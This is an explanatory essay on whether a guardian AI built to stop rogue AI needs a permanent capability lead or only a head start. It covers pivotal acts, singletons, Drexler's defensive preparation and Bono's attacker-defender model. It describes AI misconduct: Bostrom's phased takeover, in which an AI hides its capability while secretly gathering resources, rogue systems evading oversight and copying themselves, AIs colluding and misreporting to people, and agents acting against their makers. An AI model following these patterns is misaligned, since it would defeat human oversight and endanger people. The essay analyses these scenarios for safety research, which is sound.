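# Whether a guardian AI needs a permanent capability lead or only a one-time head start

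## What is the disagreement about?

A guardian AI is an AI system whose job is to keep other AI systems from causing a catastrophe, and which has few other aims. It would look for dangerous systems, shut down any already running and keep people from building more. Nobody has deployed one, but writers on AI safety have discussed the idea for more than a decade. They disagree about how far ahead of other AI systems a guardian would have to be, and for how long. Some hold that it must stay ahead of every rival for as long as rivals exist, which could mean improving without end. Others hold that a large early lead would let it take precautions that keep working after rivals catch up.

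The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, imagined an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. It would delay the singularity, the point at which AI development outpaces human understanding, either forever or until people knew how to go through it well. The guardian would have to hold back superhuman AI forever in the first case, but in the second its work would end once research had prepared people for the singularity.

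*Narrow AI Nanny*, a later paper, argues that the guardian does not need to be a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people across the board. If it were, its makers would face the same control problem they had built it to solve. The paper instead proposes using narrow AI, software that is very good at particular tasks, to gain enough control worldwide to keep anyone from creating a superintelligence. Such a guardian would be weaker than a superintelligence, so it would have to act before one existed.

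### What a guardian guards against

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against people's interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a slightly wider class in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He calls an autonomous AI system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large part of humanity, whether or not it ever does.

A system with a harmful goal would still need certain abilities to escape. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list the ones it would probably need, including evading oversight, carrying out long plans and copying itself to new machines. The usual threats might do little against a system with these abilities. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence works on an adversary that can weigh costs and change course to avoid punishment.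 An AI that secures its own computing power may not respond to sanctions, lawsuits or even force. A guardian would therefore have to find and disable the system.

That may be hard even with every government helping. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, recounts a role-playing exercise in Washington, D.C., among AI specialists and people from government. The AI in the exercise went rogue openly, and the players agreed to unplug the servers in every country. This took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and expand its power. They had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it. The result rests on the players' guesses about what a superintelligence could do, so it is weak evidence about a real escape,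 but it illustrates how a nearly complete shutdown could fail.

The other danger is a new system that somebody else builds. Bengio observes that knowing how to make a safe superintelligence would not stop other people from making a rogue one. If the method became public and the hardware cheap enough, one or a few people who wanted to commit mass killing could build one. Companies or armies could also build one without meaning to harm anyone, by giving their systems more autonomy in order to beat a competitor. This danger lasts as long as people have the knowledge and the machines, whereas the danger from an escaped system ends when its last copy is gone, although the people hunting it may not know when that happens.

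### Three ways to be ahead

A capability lead is how far one system is ahead of another, which can be measured in ability, time or resources. A lead in ability is a difference in what the systems can do. A lead in time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. A lead in resources is a difference in what each system's developer has to work with, such as chips, money and staff. The research group Epoch AI measures the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download, as an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index of ability.

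A system can be ahead on one measure and behind on another. Suppose a guardian AI takes one hour on one machine to solve a security problem that takes a rival three hours, and the rival's builders need six months to match it. The guardian is ahead in ability and in time. But if the guardian has 1,000 machines and the rival has 10,000, the guardian solves 1,000 problems an hour and the rival about 3,300. If the outcome depends on who finds one flaw first, and extra machines do not help, the guardian finds it two hours before the rival. If thousands of separate computers need defending, the rival's extra machines matter more than the guardian's greater ability.

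Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point about whole organisations in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

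A head start is a capability lead that lasts for a limited time. Its value depends on what happens during that time, and much of the disagreement is about how fast AI improves before the lead ends.

### Takeoff, self-improvement and lock-in

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The faster it is, the larger the gap in ability that a given lead in time produces. If a leader is four months ahead of its follower and ability on some scale doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.26 times as able. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as able.

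The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself or its successors more capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning of people who expect the first developer of self-improving AI to dominate everyone else. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. Shortages of chips or energy may ease too, because the same systems can design better hardware. Each advance speeds up the next, so even a small lead keeps growing. The paper reports this argument without endorsing it. The argument is weakest on resources, because a leader with a small share of the world's chips could lose to followers with many more, for the reason Christiano gave.

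If the gap widened far enough, the leader would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. But Grace notes that the copies of one AI program could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, because different owners might control different copies and use them for different ends. *Narrow AI Nanny* says a guardian needs to gain a decisive strategic advantage first and then establish worldwide control.

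Lock-in means putting arrangements in place that persist without further effort or are very hard to undo. An extreme case is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) describes in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough to stop challenges from within. A superintelligent machine in that position might be almost impossible to notice, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and otherwise leaving people alone, which is close to the friendlier proposals for a guardian. But lock-in preserves mistakes as firmly as successes, and a singleton that goes bad has no neighbours to overtake it or take in its refugees, as a state would.

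### The two views

One argument for a permanent lead is that attackers improve. Every defence relies on assumptions about what an attacker can do, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that in computer security these assumptions become less reliable as AI agents grow more capable and more common. A guardian that stopped improving would become less reliable for the same reason. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, which suggests that a controller needs at least as much expressivity as the system it controls, meaning roughly as many possible responses as that system has possible moves. Matching an attacker's capabilities may not be enough either, because a defender has to stay within the law, which *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls a fundamental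 asymmetry. Rivals will also keep advancing. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks people who want the United States to reach human-level AI a year or two before China what good it is to beat a rival and then stand by while the rival catches up. On this view, protection lasts only as long as the lead, so the guardian must improve at least as fast as the fastest-improving system it may have to stop.

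Those who think a head start is enough argue that a guardian can use its lead to change the conditions under which later rivals arise, and that these changes can outlast the lead. Bostrom argued in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to prevent others from catching up, above all in the fields that matter for its own security. Amadori and colleagues describe how believers in such a lead think a state might use it to stop every other AI programme by threat or force, or to press other countries into an agreement against spreading the technology. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls an action on this scale a pivotal act.) An equally talented later developer would then lack the materials or opportunity to make a new system dangerous. On this view, once the guardian has made these changes, it could stop improving and even fall behind, and people would still be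 safe.

### Where the views part

The disagreement is about whether a guardian AI must keep improving to keep people safe. This is slightly different from whether it will stay ahead, since a guardian that halted all other AI development would keep its lead permanently without improving further. Whether the guardian must keep improving depends on two questions.

One disagreement is about whether prevention can be finished. Some protective work consists of one-time measures, which keep working once somebody has taken them, as a repaired flaw in a program stays repaired. Other work is recurring defence, such as detection and response, which defenders must renew as attackers improve. If a guardian needs only one-time measures, its work has an end. A hidden rogue AI is the hard case because nobody can easily confirm that the search is over. The newsletter post about the Washington exercise raises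 the question of whether people must keep building more powerful AI "indefinitely" in case a rogue system is hiding somewhere, or may stop at some point.

The disagreement is also about whether a late rival can undo what the guardian has done. If a system at least as able as the guardian appeared twenty years after the guardian had completed every planned step, measures that depend on outwitting attackers would probably fail against it. Measures that deny it something it needs, such as enough computing power, might hold, provided that it could not obtain the missing thing by stealth or persuasion. So even if the guardian could finish its work during a head start, the head start would not be enough if a later rival could reverse that work.

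### Where AI stands in December 2026

No AI system serves as a guardian today. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list using some AI systems to oversee others as a research direction still in development. In February 2026 they also judged that existing AI systems could not bring about a loss of control, because agents failed at long tasks and could not reliably keep themselves running when people tried to shut them down. That judgement is ten months old, and they noted that the length of task an agent can complete alone had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would now be more than two and a half times as long. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeated the reassurance in September, but added that some recent AI agents had acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble the rogue agents people fear.

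Other models would also be close behind a guardian built now. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest public ones, and once a developer publishes a model's files, nobody can recall them.

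## How would a head start be turned into lasting protection?

A guardian AI built today would probably have only months before its followers caught up, so it would have to use that time to create protection that outlasts its lead. Three plans for doing this are well known. Bostrom describes how a leading AI could take control of the world and keep anyone else from competing with it. Yudkowsky suggests that a guardian could carry out one drastic act that stops every other dangerous project. The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks people could use very capable AI to build strong defences before a hostile system of similar ability exists, without anyone taking over.

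### Taking control of the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether it would then use that advantage to suppress its competitors and form a singleton. A project could gain the advantage but fail to use it this way, and it would then lose the advantage when others caught up.

Bostrom's historical example is nuclear weapons, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. He considers two ways it might have made this monopoly permanent. It could have threatened to bomb the factories of any country that began a nuclear programme, and carried out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used its bombs as a bargaining chip to set up a strong world government, which would have stopped every country from building its own. In 1946 the United States proposed international control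 of nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union refused, and three years later tested its own bomb. The American arsenal was very small at first, so it is unclear whether the United States could have forced other countries to comply.

Bostrom gives reasons why a human government with a head start might hold back. People tend to value each extra bit of power less than the last, and they avoid risking what they already have. Officials are often unsure how strong their side is, and large organisations struggle to coordinate a takeover. He thinks a superintelligent AI might not have these inhibitions. That would make a guardian more likely to turn its head start into lasting control, and more dangerous if its goals were wrong.

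The book also describes an AI takeover in phases. Programmers improve the AI until it is better at designing AI than they are, and it then improves itself quickly. Next it secretly gathers money, computing power and influence, and hides how capable it has become. It acts openly only when it is too strong for resistance to matter. The AI in Bostrom's story is hostile to people, but a guardian that meant to form a singleton would go through much the same steps. Its makers might know about the plan, but it would have to hide the plan from other governments, which might attack it.

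*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Rivals could use the same methods against a guardian they feared, ending its head start before the guardian had used it.

If the plan worked, a single agency would control the chips, laboratories and weapons that any rival would need. It would have to remain stronger than everybody else, but it could do this by holding others back, without improving itself. Bostrom argues that such an agency, which he calls a singleton, would need only fairly modest abilities to settle much of the reachable universe, provided it was patient, careful about risks to humanity's survival and free of intelligent opponents. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A rogue AI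 that survived the takeover would be an intelligent opponent, and so would a disloyal faction inside the singleton, so the singleton would have to keep looking for both.

### One decisive act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict because people are tempted to call any work that slightly helps AI safety "pivotal". The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, until one turns up. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but a card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not.

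Arbital lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, among the achievements that do not count, since neither would settle how to make AI safe.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of an act that might be enough is destroying every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train and run advanced AI. A guardian could do this during its lead with tiny machines that sought out the chips. Yudkowsky says he does not advocate this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, and he thinks the real one would be different.

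His test is whether the act prevents any other AI from destroying the world a year later. In 2022 he expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining that ability. Building a harmless AI fails this test because it doesn't stop the other five.

Destroying the chips might fail it too, because the factories, designs and engineers would remain. In an online debate that year, one participant asked what the team would do next, since every government would now treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding. Another agreed that the act would not be pivotal unless something also kept people from making new chips, and suggested machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to wipe out and do little else. The first participant expected engineers to design chips that the machines would not recognise as GPUs. On this argument, any act with a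 lasting effect would force the team to become a world government backed by AI, as in Bostrom's plan.

Other pivotal acts would use the lead to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. A one-month lead would then give each of them more than 800 years to work. The entry notes that they might still fail. Even if they succeeded, they would have to apply their solution before somebody else built a rogue system.

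A delay can also be part of a pivotal act. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to using the term for anything that holds back human-level AI by a few years or decades, but one reply to the post accepts that a delay would count if people had a second plan to go with it. If that plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after human-level AI, a six-year delay is enough. Goertzel's temporary AI Nanny would work this way, holding off rivals only until the second plan was finished.

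All of this assumes that a guardian could perform such a feat. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first human-level AI probably could not, if takeoff is slow. It would be unable to build tiny chip-destroying machines and would have to use ordinary methods, such as hacking into rival projects' software to sabotage them. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, was designed for one type of equipment at one Iranian nuclear plant, and it wrecked perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges there. A guardian would have to do much better than that, against many projects that it knew less about. Its rivals would also repair the damage, so it would have to keep attacking them and stay better at hacking than they were at defending themselves.

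### Could a weak guardian do it?

A guardian too weak to cause a catastrophe would be much easier to trust. Yudkowsky calls such a system "passively safe" and argues that no such system could perform a pivotal act. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch quotes this claim at length and accepts it in his 2022 essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot perform the act now because others oppose them and are about as capable as they are. A weak AI would not be enough to change that, so the team needs a system that can do things its own members could not have worked out. He thinks that whatever lets a system solve the problems its makers care about will also let it solve others, just as nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. So a system that can find and destroy every GPU on Earth can also do enormous harm.

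If he is right, one-time plans lose much of their appeal. They are attractive because people would have to trust a guardian with great power only briefly. But people would still have to make it trustworthy before it first acted, and they could not learn from a failure that killed everyone. The head start would have to be long enough to solve that problem and to use the guardian. This doesn't favor a permanent lead, though, because a guardian that kept improving would be at least as powerful, and its makers would have to make sure that each new version was still safe.

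Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists is plausible but unproven. His main evidence is that people have looked for one and have not found it. *Narrow AI Nanny* assumes that narrow skills would be enough, but Yudkowsky would reply that the work needs broader ones. He also assumes that human opposition will stay as it is. If AI systems too weak to be dangerous persuaded governments that the danger was real, people might be able to do things they cannot do today. Critch builds his proposal on this possibility.

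### Should one project plan to act alone?

Critch argued in 2022 that a project which plans to shut down all other AI projects by force does harm long before it acts. Other developers would learn of the plan, because staff change jobs and talk. Fearing for their property and perhaps their safety, they would try harder to build a powerful AI first and take more risks to do so. The project would also have to hire people willing to break into other companies' systems, and its executives would have reason to worry that one of them might someday use the AI against their own company. As the team grew, its members would trust each other less and suspect anyone who disagreed with the plan. If they did build a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before someone stopped them, and they might act rashly.

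Like his opponents, Critch thinks that if the world lets every AI project continue, one of them will probably build a system that causes human extinction. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the leading project must stop the others itself. Before it has an AI that powerful, it will probably have other surprising ones, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those people could then help regulate the technology. Critch even wants humanity to have ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses, as long as AI developers don't do the planning.

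*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests a way for many actors to achieve the same result. Its example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one laboratory built all this and imposed it on the world, but some companies and governments could instead design the emitters while others installed them in their own territory, so that the change happened piece by piece. Critch admits that this would require a great deal of coordination and might fail, but he thinks it would still be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one laboratory.

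The researcher John Wentworth doubted that governments would cooperate. They had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although its dangers were well known. That should have been easier than banning dangerous AI, because people understand why plagues are frightening and nobody makes a fortune from the research. He also objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without asking which approach would reduce the risk of extinction more. He thought a project that planned to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to carry out a pivotal act, even allowing for the hostility it would cause.

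Critch answered that Wentworth was ignoring the lead-up to the act. A project would have to spend years preparing for it, and the preparation would frighten people all that time. Wentworth's estimate is also only a judgement, and it concerns the chance of performing the act, not the chance that the act turns out well. In a later review, Wentworth conceded that governments had come slightly closer to banning research into more capable AI over the previous year, though there was still no ban.

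Yudkowsky replied that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. He had chosen to talk about burning GPUs because it was obviously drastic. If many governments together imposed the immune system by force, the result might be no gentler than a pivotal act.

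Another reply gives a reason to doubt that the immune system could ever be finished. To find rogue AI among all the world's computers, it would need complicated software that took in information from many sources and that engineers kept updating. Such software is very hard to secure, and an AI much better at hacking than people might switch off the alarm. The builders would then have to keep their system ahead of the best hackers, even if they had installed the emitters only once.

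One commenter proposed as a compromise that nobody should start a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but that a responsible developer that found itself able to perform one should do it. This would remove some of the hostility that worried Critch. As the commenter recognised, the developer might still make a rash decision, because it would have to judge whether its own AI was safe while its competitors were catching up.

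People also disagree about whether a single act is the right thing to look for. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one critic compares AI to a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe mainly by adding layers of protection at many points, so that one failure does not lead to another. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody would design a safety programme around such raids. A defender of pivotal acts replies that AI is unlike anything that has happened before, and that many small improvements may never add up to an end of the danger. The nuclear comparison is fair for preventing ordinary accidents, but it works less well for an enemy that looks for gaps between the layers.

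Some researchers are now developing more detailed plans that involve many actors. On a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, discussed "AI 2040", a proposal for delaying superintelligence. Under the proposal, the United States and China would become much more open about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race the other. Neither country would need a lead, but the protection would last only as long as both kept to the arrangement.

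### Preparing before an enemy exists

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task such as translating text or designing a machine. Some of these services would develop new AI, so progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself. By the time somebody built a superintelligent agent with its own goals, other people would already have AI with superintelligent ability in most fields.

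This order of events would give the defenders their head start. They could use AI services to design, test and mass-produce defences before any hostile agent of that ability existed. Drexler calls this unopposed preparation. A hostile agent that appeared later would start with few resources and face defences already in place.

Drexler writes that a well-prepared world need not be vulnerable to a later takeover by superintelligent agents if it can draw on extensive superintelligent-level security resources. He does not say that the world will prepare. He also warns that the same AI services could help people build dangerous agents, so the preparation would have to come early enough to counter them.

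This plan does not require any country or company to rule the others. Some hostile agents might go on existing, as long as they could not do much damage. The plan leaves a large stock of defences and the services that maintain them. No single guardian would have to stay cleverer than every rival. The defenders could lose their head start, and perhaps their lead in ability, but as a group they would need to keep far more computers, factories and sensors than an attacker could get.

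*My response to AI 2027* (2025) gives a concrete version of this idea, in reply to a scenario where the most advanced AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons around 2030, after rapid industrial growth. The essay argues that if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by then, the second-strongest could surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters that stop diseases from spreading. These would work even against several pandemics at once, or against chemicals that become dangerous only in combination. The argument is good as far as it goes, because whatever makes the attack fast should make the defence fast too. But somebody would have to order the equipment before the attack, when it would seem expensive and unnecessary, and the strongest AI could attack before the work was finished.

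Drexler also relies on deterrence. *Drexler on AI Risk* reports his view that powerful states and companies would not try to take over the world, because others would probably stop them and the attempt would end badly for them. For example, anyone trying to rule the world would have to overthrow the government of China, which would respond to a credible attempt. The post calls this view somewhat naive, since one developer might get far ahead of the rest. It compares Drexler's hope for the world to heating a body of water past its boiling point without a single bubble forming.

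His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* answers part of this objection. He argues that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows how fast rivals are moving, what they have built in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would go. Very capable AI could also make everyone so much richer that a larger share of the world's wealth would no longer be worth a war. He therefore thinks governments that had been competing could still switch to a defensive strategy quite late, and that AI would let them build defences on a scale that made attacking pointless. This would persuade a cautious government, but it might not persuade one that believed it was about to lose, or an AI that did not care about wealth.

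Perhaps the most serious objection is that the plan would take away people's freedom after all. *Take 6*, a short essay on Drexler's report, argues that only a police state could keep every newcomer from upsetting the balance. Anyone may build an AI now, and lasting stability would probably require ending that freedom. Governments would also have to restrict what people could ask of existing superintelligent systems. These restrictions would have to keep growing, because destroying the world takes less skill as technology improves. The people in power when the new AI arrived would use it to keep things as they were.

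Drexler proposes to reduce the intrusion through "structured transparency", arrangements that reveal particular facts and keep the rest secret. For instance, software could remove private details from records, and inspectors could need permission from several parties before seeing anything. This could limit how much the authorities learn about ordinary people, but it would not limit their power to stop someone from building an AI. A reader of *Take 6* asked why the problem was specific to Drexler's plan, since any system that keeps people from developing rogue AI seems to require the same thing. The author agreed that the problem was not very specific to the plan.

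## Why might a guardian have to stay ahead for good?

Any plan for making a head start last has to work against systems that nobody has built yet. People who think a guardian needs a permanent lead doubt that anyone can prepare for those systems in advance. They argue that rivals keep improving, and that each improvement makes possible some attacks nobody has prepared for. The guardian has to stop every serious attack, because even one success may be irreversible. A rogue AI in control of the world would not give people a second chance. If all of this is true, a guardian that stopped improving would eventually fail, and nobody could repair the damage.

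### Why one failure matters so much

Computer security offers the best evidence that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes this cycle for malicious software. Defenders train a model to recognise harmful programs. Attackers then alter a program until the model no longer recognises it, while keeping it just as harmful, and they can automate this process. The defenders retrain the model or combine several detectors, and the attackers look for new ways to avoid detection, such as making a program wait before it does anything harmful. Li and Zhu think this cycle comes with any defence that learns from examples, so they expect "a continuous race rather than a terminal victory".

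Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close all of them and keep their systems usable and affordable. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* applies this to a takeover of the world. If a hostile AI can take over by winning in one field, such as biological weapons, the defenders' success in every other field does not help. Adding more defences helps only if an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose three defences each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently. If an attack has to get past all three, one in a thousand succeeds. If each guards a separate route and the attacker tries all three, it has a 27% chance of getting in.

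Attackers have a similar problem, though. A rogue AI might have to escape, find computers, raise money and recruit helpers before it could do anything decisive, and people might need to notice only one of these steps to respond. If an attack had twenty steps, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery, it would go unnoticed only about 12% of the time. So defenders are at the greatest disadvantage against attacks with few steps, or when they could do little with a warning.

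The argument for a permanent lead depends most on the premise that a failure may be irreversible. Criminals often break into companies' computers, and most of the companies recover. Li and Zhu therefore do not conclude from the endless race that defenders must stay ahead. They think breaches are inevitable and that defenders should limit the damage, keep essential services running and recover quickly.

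Suppose a guardian has a 1% chance of failing each year. If people can recover from every failure, they will suffer about one a century. If the first failure is final, they have about a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. A permanent lead would not solve this by itself, because a guardian that kept the same lead, and so the same 1% risk, would also fail eventually. To keep people safe over the very long run, it would have to keep reducing the yearly risk, perhaps by widening its lead or preventing attacks altogether.

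Making failures recoverable is another way to avoid needing a permanent lead. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents where regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. It proposes preparations that would make regaining control possible, though still costly, in some of the second group, such as physical switches that let people shut down energy supplies quickly. If enough of these preparations worked, a rogue AI could sometimes beat the guardian without permanently ending human control. The guardian would still have to respond to new attacks, but it would not have to stop every one.

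### How far ahead would it have to be?

When people say that a guardian must stay ahead, they may mean that it must always be more capable than its strongest rival, that it must improve at least as fast, or that it can trail slightly if it has far more resources. These are different claims, since a guardian could improve as fast as a rival and remain a month behind forever. It could also start far ahead, improve more slowly, and might still keep its lead for years.

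Yann LeCun comes closest to asking for a strict lead in ability. In an interview with TIME in early 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued for publishing AI openly so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". If somebody built a harmful system, he said, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, just as police and armies stop dangerous people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force.

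The comparison with the police fits the claim about resources better. Police usually win because there are more of them, they have legal powers and they can keep looking for years, even though they are not cleverer than every criminal. Open publication would also give both sides the same models, so the good side would have to be ahead in something else, such as computing power.

LeCun also assumes that AI improves gradually. He told TIME that nobody will switch on a gigantic computer that takes over the world a minute later. If one system did jump far ahead, the good AIs would be smarter only if that system was one of them. In October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had acted against their makers' wishes, he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

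LeCun suggested in an earlier post, which he labelled as not really serious, that a guardian could win without being more capable overall. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* but does not answer the suggestion because it was a joke. LeCun imagined a narrow AI built only to destroy a malevolent general AI. He thought the narrow AI would win if both had equal computing power, because the general AI would have to spend some of its effort on taking over the world. Specialisation is an advantage, but the general AI could postpone its other plans and put all its effort into surviving. The guardian might also need broad abilities to find an enemy that could hide anywhere, which is Yudkowsky's objection to weak guardians.

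In an October 2007 talk at Stanford, partly transcribed by a member of Katja Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a different arrangement. He expected AIs to think too fast for people to monitor, "but AIs could monitor AIs". Many AIs and people would live under a constitution, and each would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. No single AI would need to be ahead of the others, but each would have to improve fast enough that the group could still overpower any one member.

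Omohundro said that thinking about such a society was only beginning, and the proposal leaves hard questions open. If one member suddenly improved much faster than the rest, the others might be unable to stop it. The members might also collude to break the rules and share the gains, which people could not easily detect because they would be relying on the AIs to report it.

Sebastian Hagen, another member of the reading group, argued that a guardian with a large enough head start in hardware would not have to stop every dangerous AI before its release. It could safely contain one afterwards by interfering with its machines, without attacking people.

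### Why more defence can make attacking more worthwhile

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives the idea of keeping pace a mathematical form. The model concerns computer security, and it has an attacker and a defender who each decide how much AI to use. The chance that an attack succeeds is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of success before either side uses AI, d is the amount of AI the defender uses, and s is how much the defender can observe. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger, which the model represents by h, a number that starts at 1 and rises as the attacker uses more AI. It also lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defence, because the attacker works out how to defeat whatever defences it meets. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

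The arms race ratio, R, compares what each side gains from using a little more AI. It is the amount by which a little more attack raises the chance of success, divided by the amount by which a little more defence lowers it. When R is below 1, an extra unit of defence does more good than an extra unit of attack does harm. Bono derives

R = h′(1 + δds) / (hδs) + |δ′|d / δ

where h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker adds AI. The first part of the sum is the attacker's return from stronger attacks. The other part is the return from wearing down the defences, which Bono calls the erosion premium. It is zero when there are no defences to wear down, and it grows as the defender adds more.

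Suppose, for example, that attacks succeed half the time at first and that δs starts at 1. The attacker's AI initially strengthens attacks and weakens defences, both at 50% per unit. The table shows what the attacker would gain from starting to use AI against different amounts of defence.

| Units of defence | Chance of success before the attacker uses AI | Initial gain per unit of attacking AI | R |
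|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5 percentage points | 0.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 16.7 percentage points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 17% | 12.5 percentage points | 4.5 |
| 8 | 10% | 8.5 percentage points | 8.5 |

The first unit of defence makes everyone safer, but it also makes the attacker's AI a third more useful, because there is now something for it to defeat. Much heavier defence eventually lowers the attacker's return again, but R keeps rising because each extra unit of defence achieves less than the last. A high R therefore means that further defence achieves little compared with further attack, not that the defender is losing.

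In Bono's model, the race settles down unless the defences are extremely fragile. Both sides keep spending on AI, but neither has to keep increasing how much it uses. They reach the same steady state wherever they begin, so a head start reduces the defender's early losses but makes no difference later. This suggests that a head start would not be enough for a guardian, but the model's defender cannot disarm its rivals, which is what a guardian would use its head start to do. The model also treats a successful attack as damage that never ends the contest.

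The steady state depends on how good AI is at attacking, which may keep improving. Before either side has used any AI, R equals α / (δs), where α is how much the first unit of AI strengthens an attack. If better technology doubled α, the defender would have to double δ or s to keep R the same. This is close to the claim that a guardian must improve as fast as its rivals, except that the defender could keep up by observing more instead of becoming more capable.

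Observation matters even more when there are many computers to defend. Suppose a defender must divide its attention equally among 1,000 of them. If what it learns from an attack on one computer doesn't help it protect the others, R is 1,000 times as large as with a single computer. If a warning from one computer is a tenth as useful for protecting the others as for protecting that one, R is only about ten times as large. If warnings are fully useful everywhere, the number of computers doesn't affect R.

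A guardian that can see attacks all over the world has an advantage, as does a society like Omohundro's if its members share what they notice. Bono expects separate organisations to share too little, because each would bear the burden of sharing while everyone benefited, though this is an economic argument and not a result of the model. Better sharing may not deter attackers with enough to gain, whom Bono expects to switch to simpler attacks that leave fewer traces.

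### Hunting a rogue AI

Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) covers what the United States could do quickly and alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world. One option is a "hunter/killer AI" that would break into the computers running the rogue AI and remove it. Vermeer thinks this looks more promising than shutting down the internet or setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, but the idea is still highly speculative.

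A hunter/killer AI would have to be able to enter new systems, keep running there, and defeat an adaptive enemy with a lot of computing power, while people remained in control of it. Vermeer doubts that it could both defeat such an enemy and stay under human control. The guardrails that kept it under control might give it less independence than its enemy, and it might lose as a result.

Gruetzemacher writes that the hunter "will likely need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI". This claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, anyone who released the hunter would risk it becoming a rogue AI itself.

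Vermeer sees one way around the problem, since the rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while governments could give the hunter whole data centres. If ability depends mostly on computing power, that advantage might make up for the constraints on the hunter. This is the clearest argument that a guardian with far more resources could succeed even if it is less capable than its enemy. Extra resources would help more with checking millions of computers for copies of the rogue AI than with foiling one clever plan.

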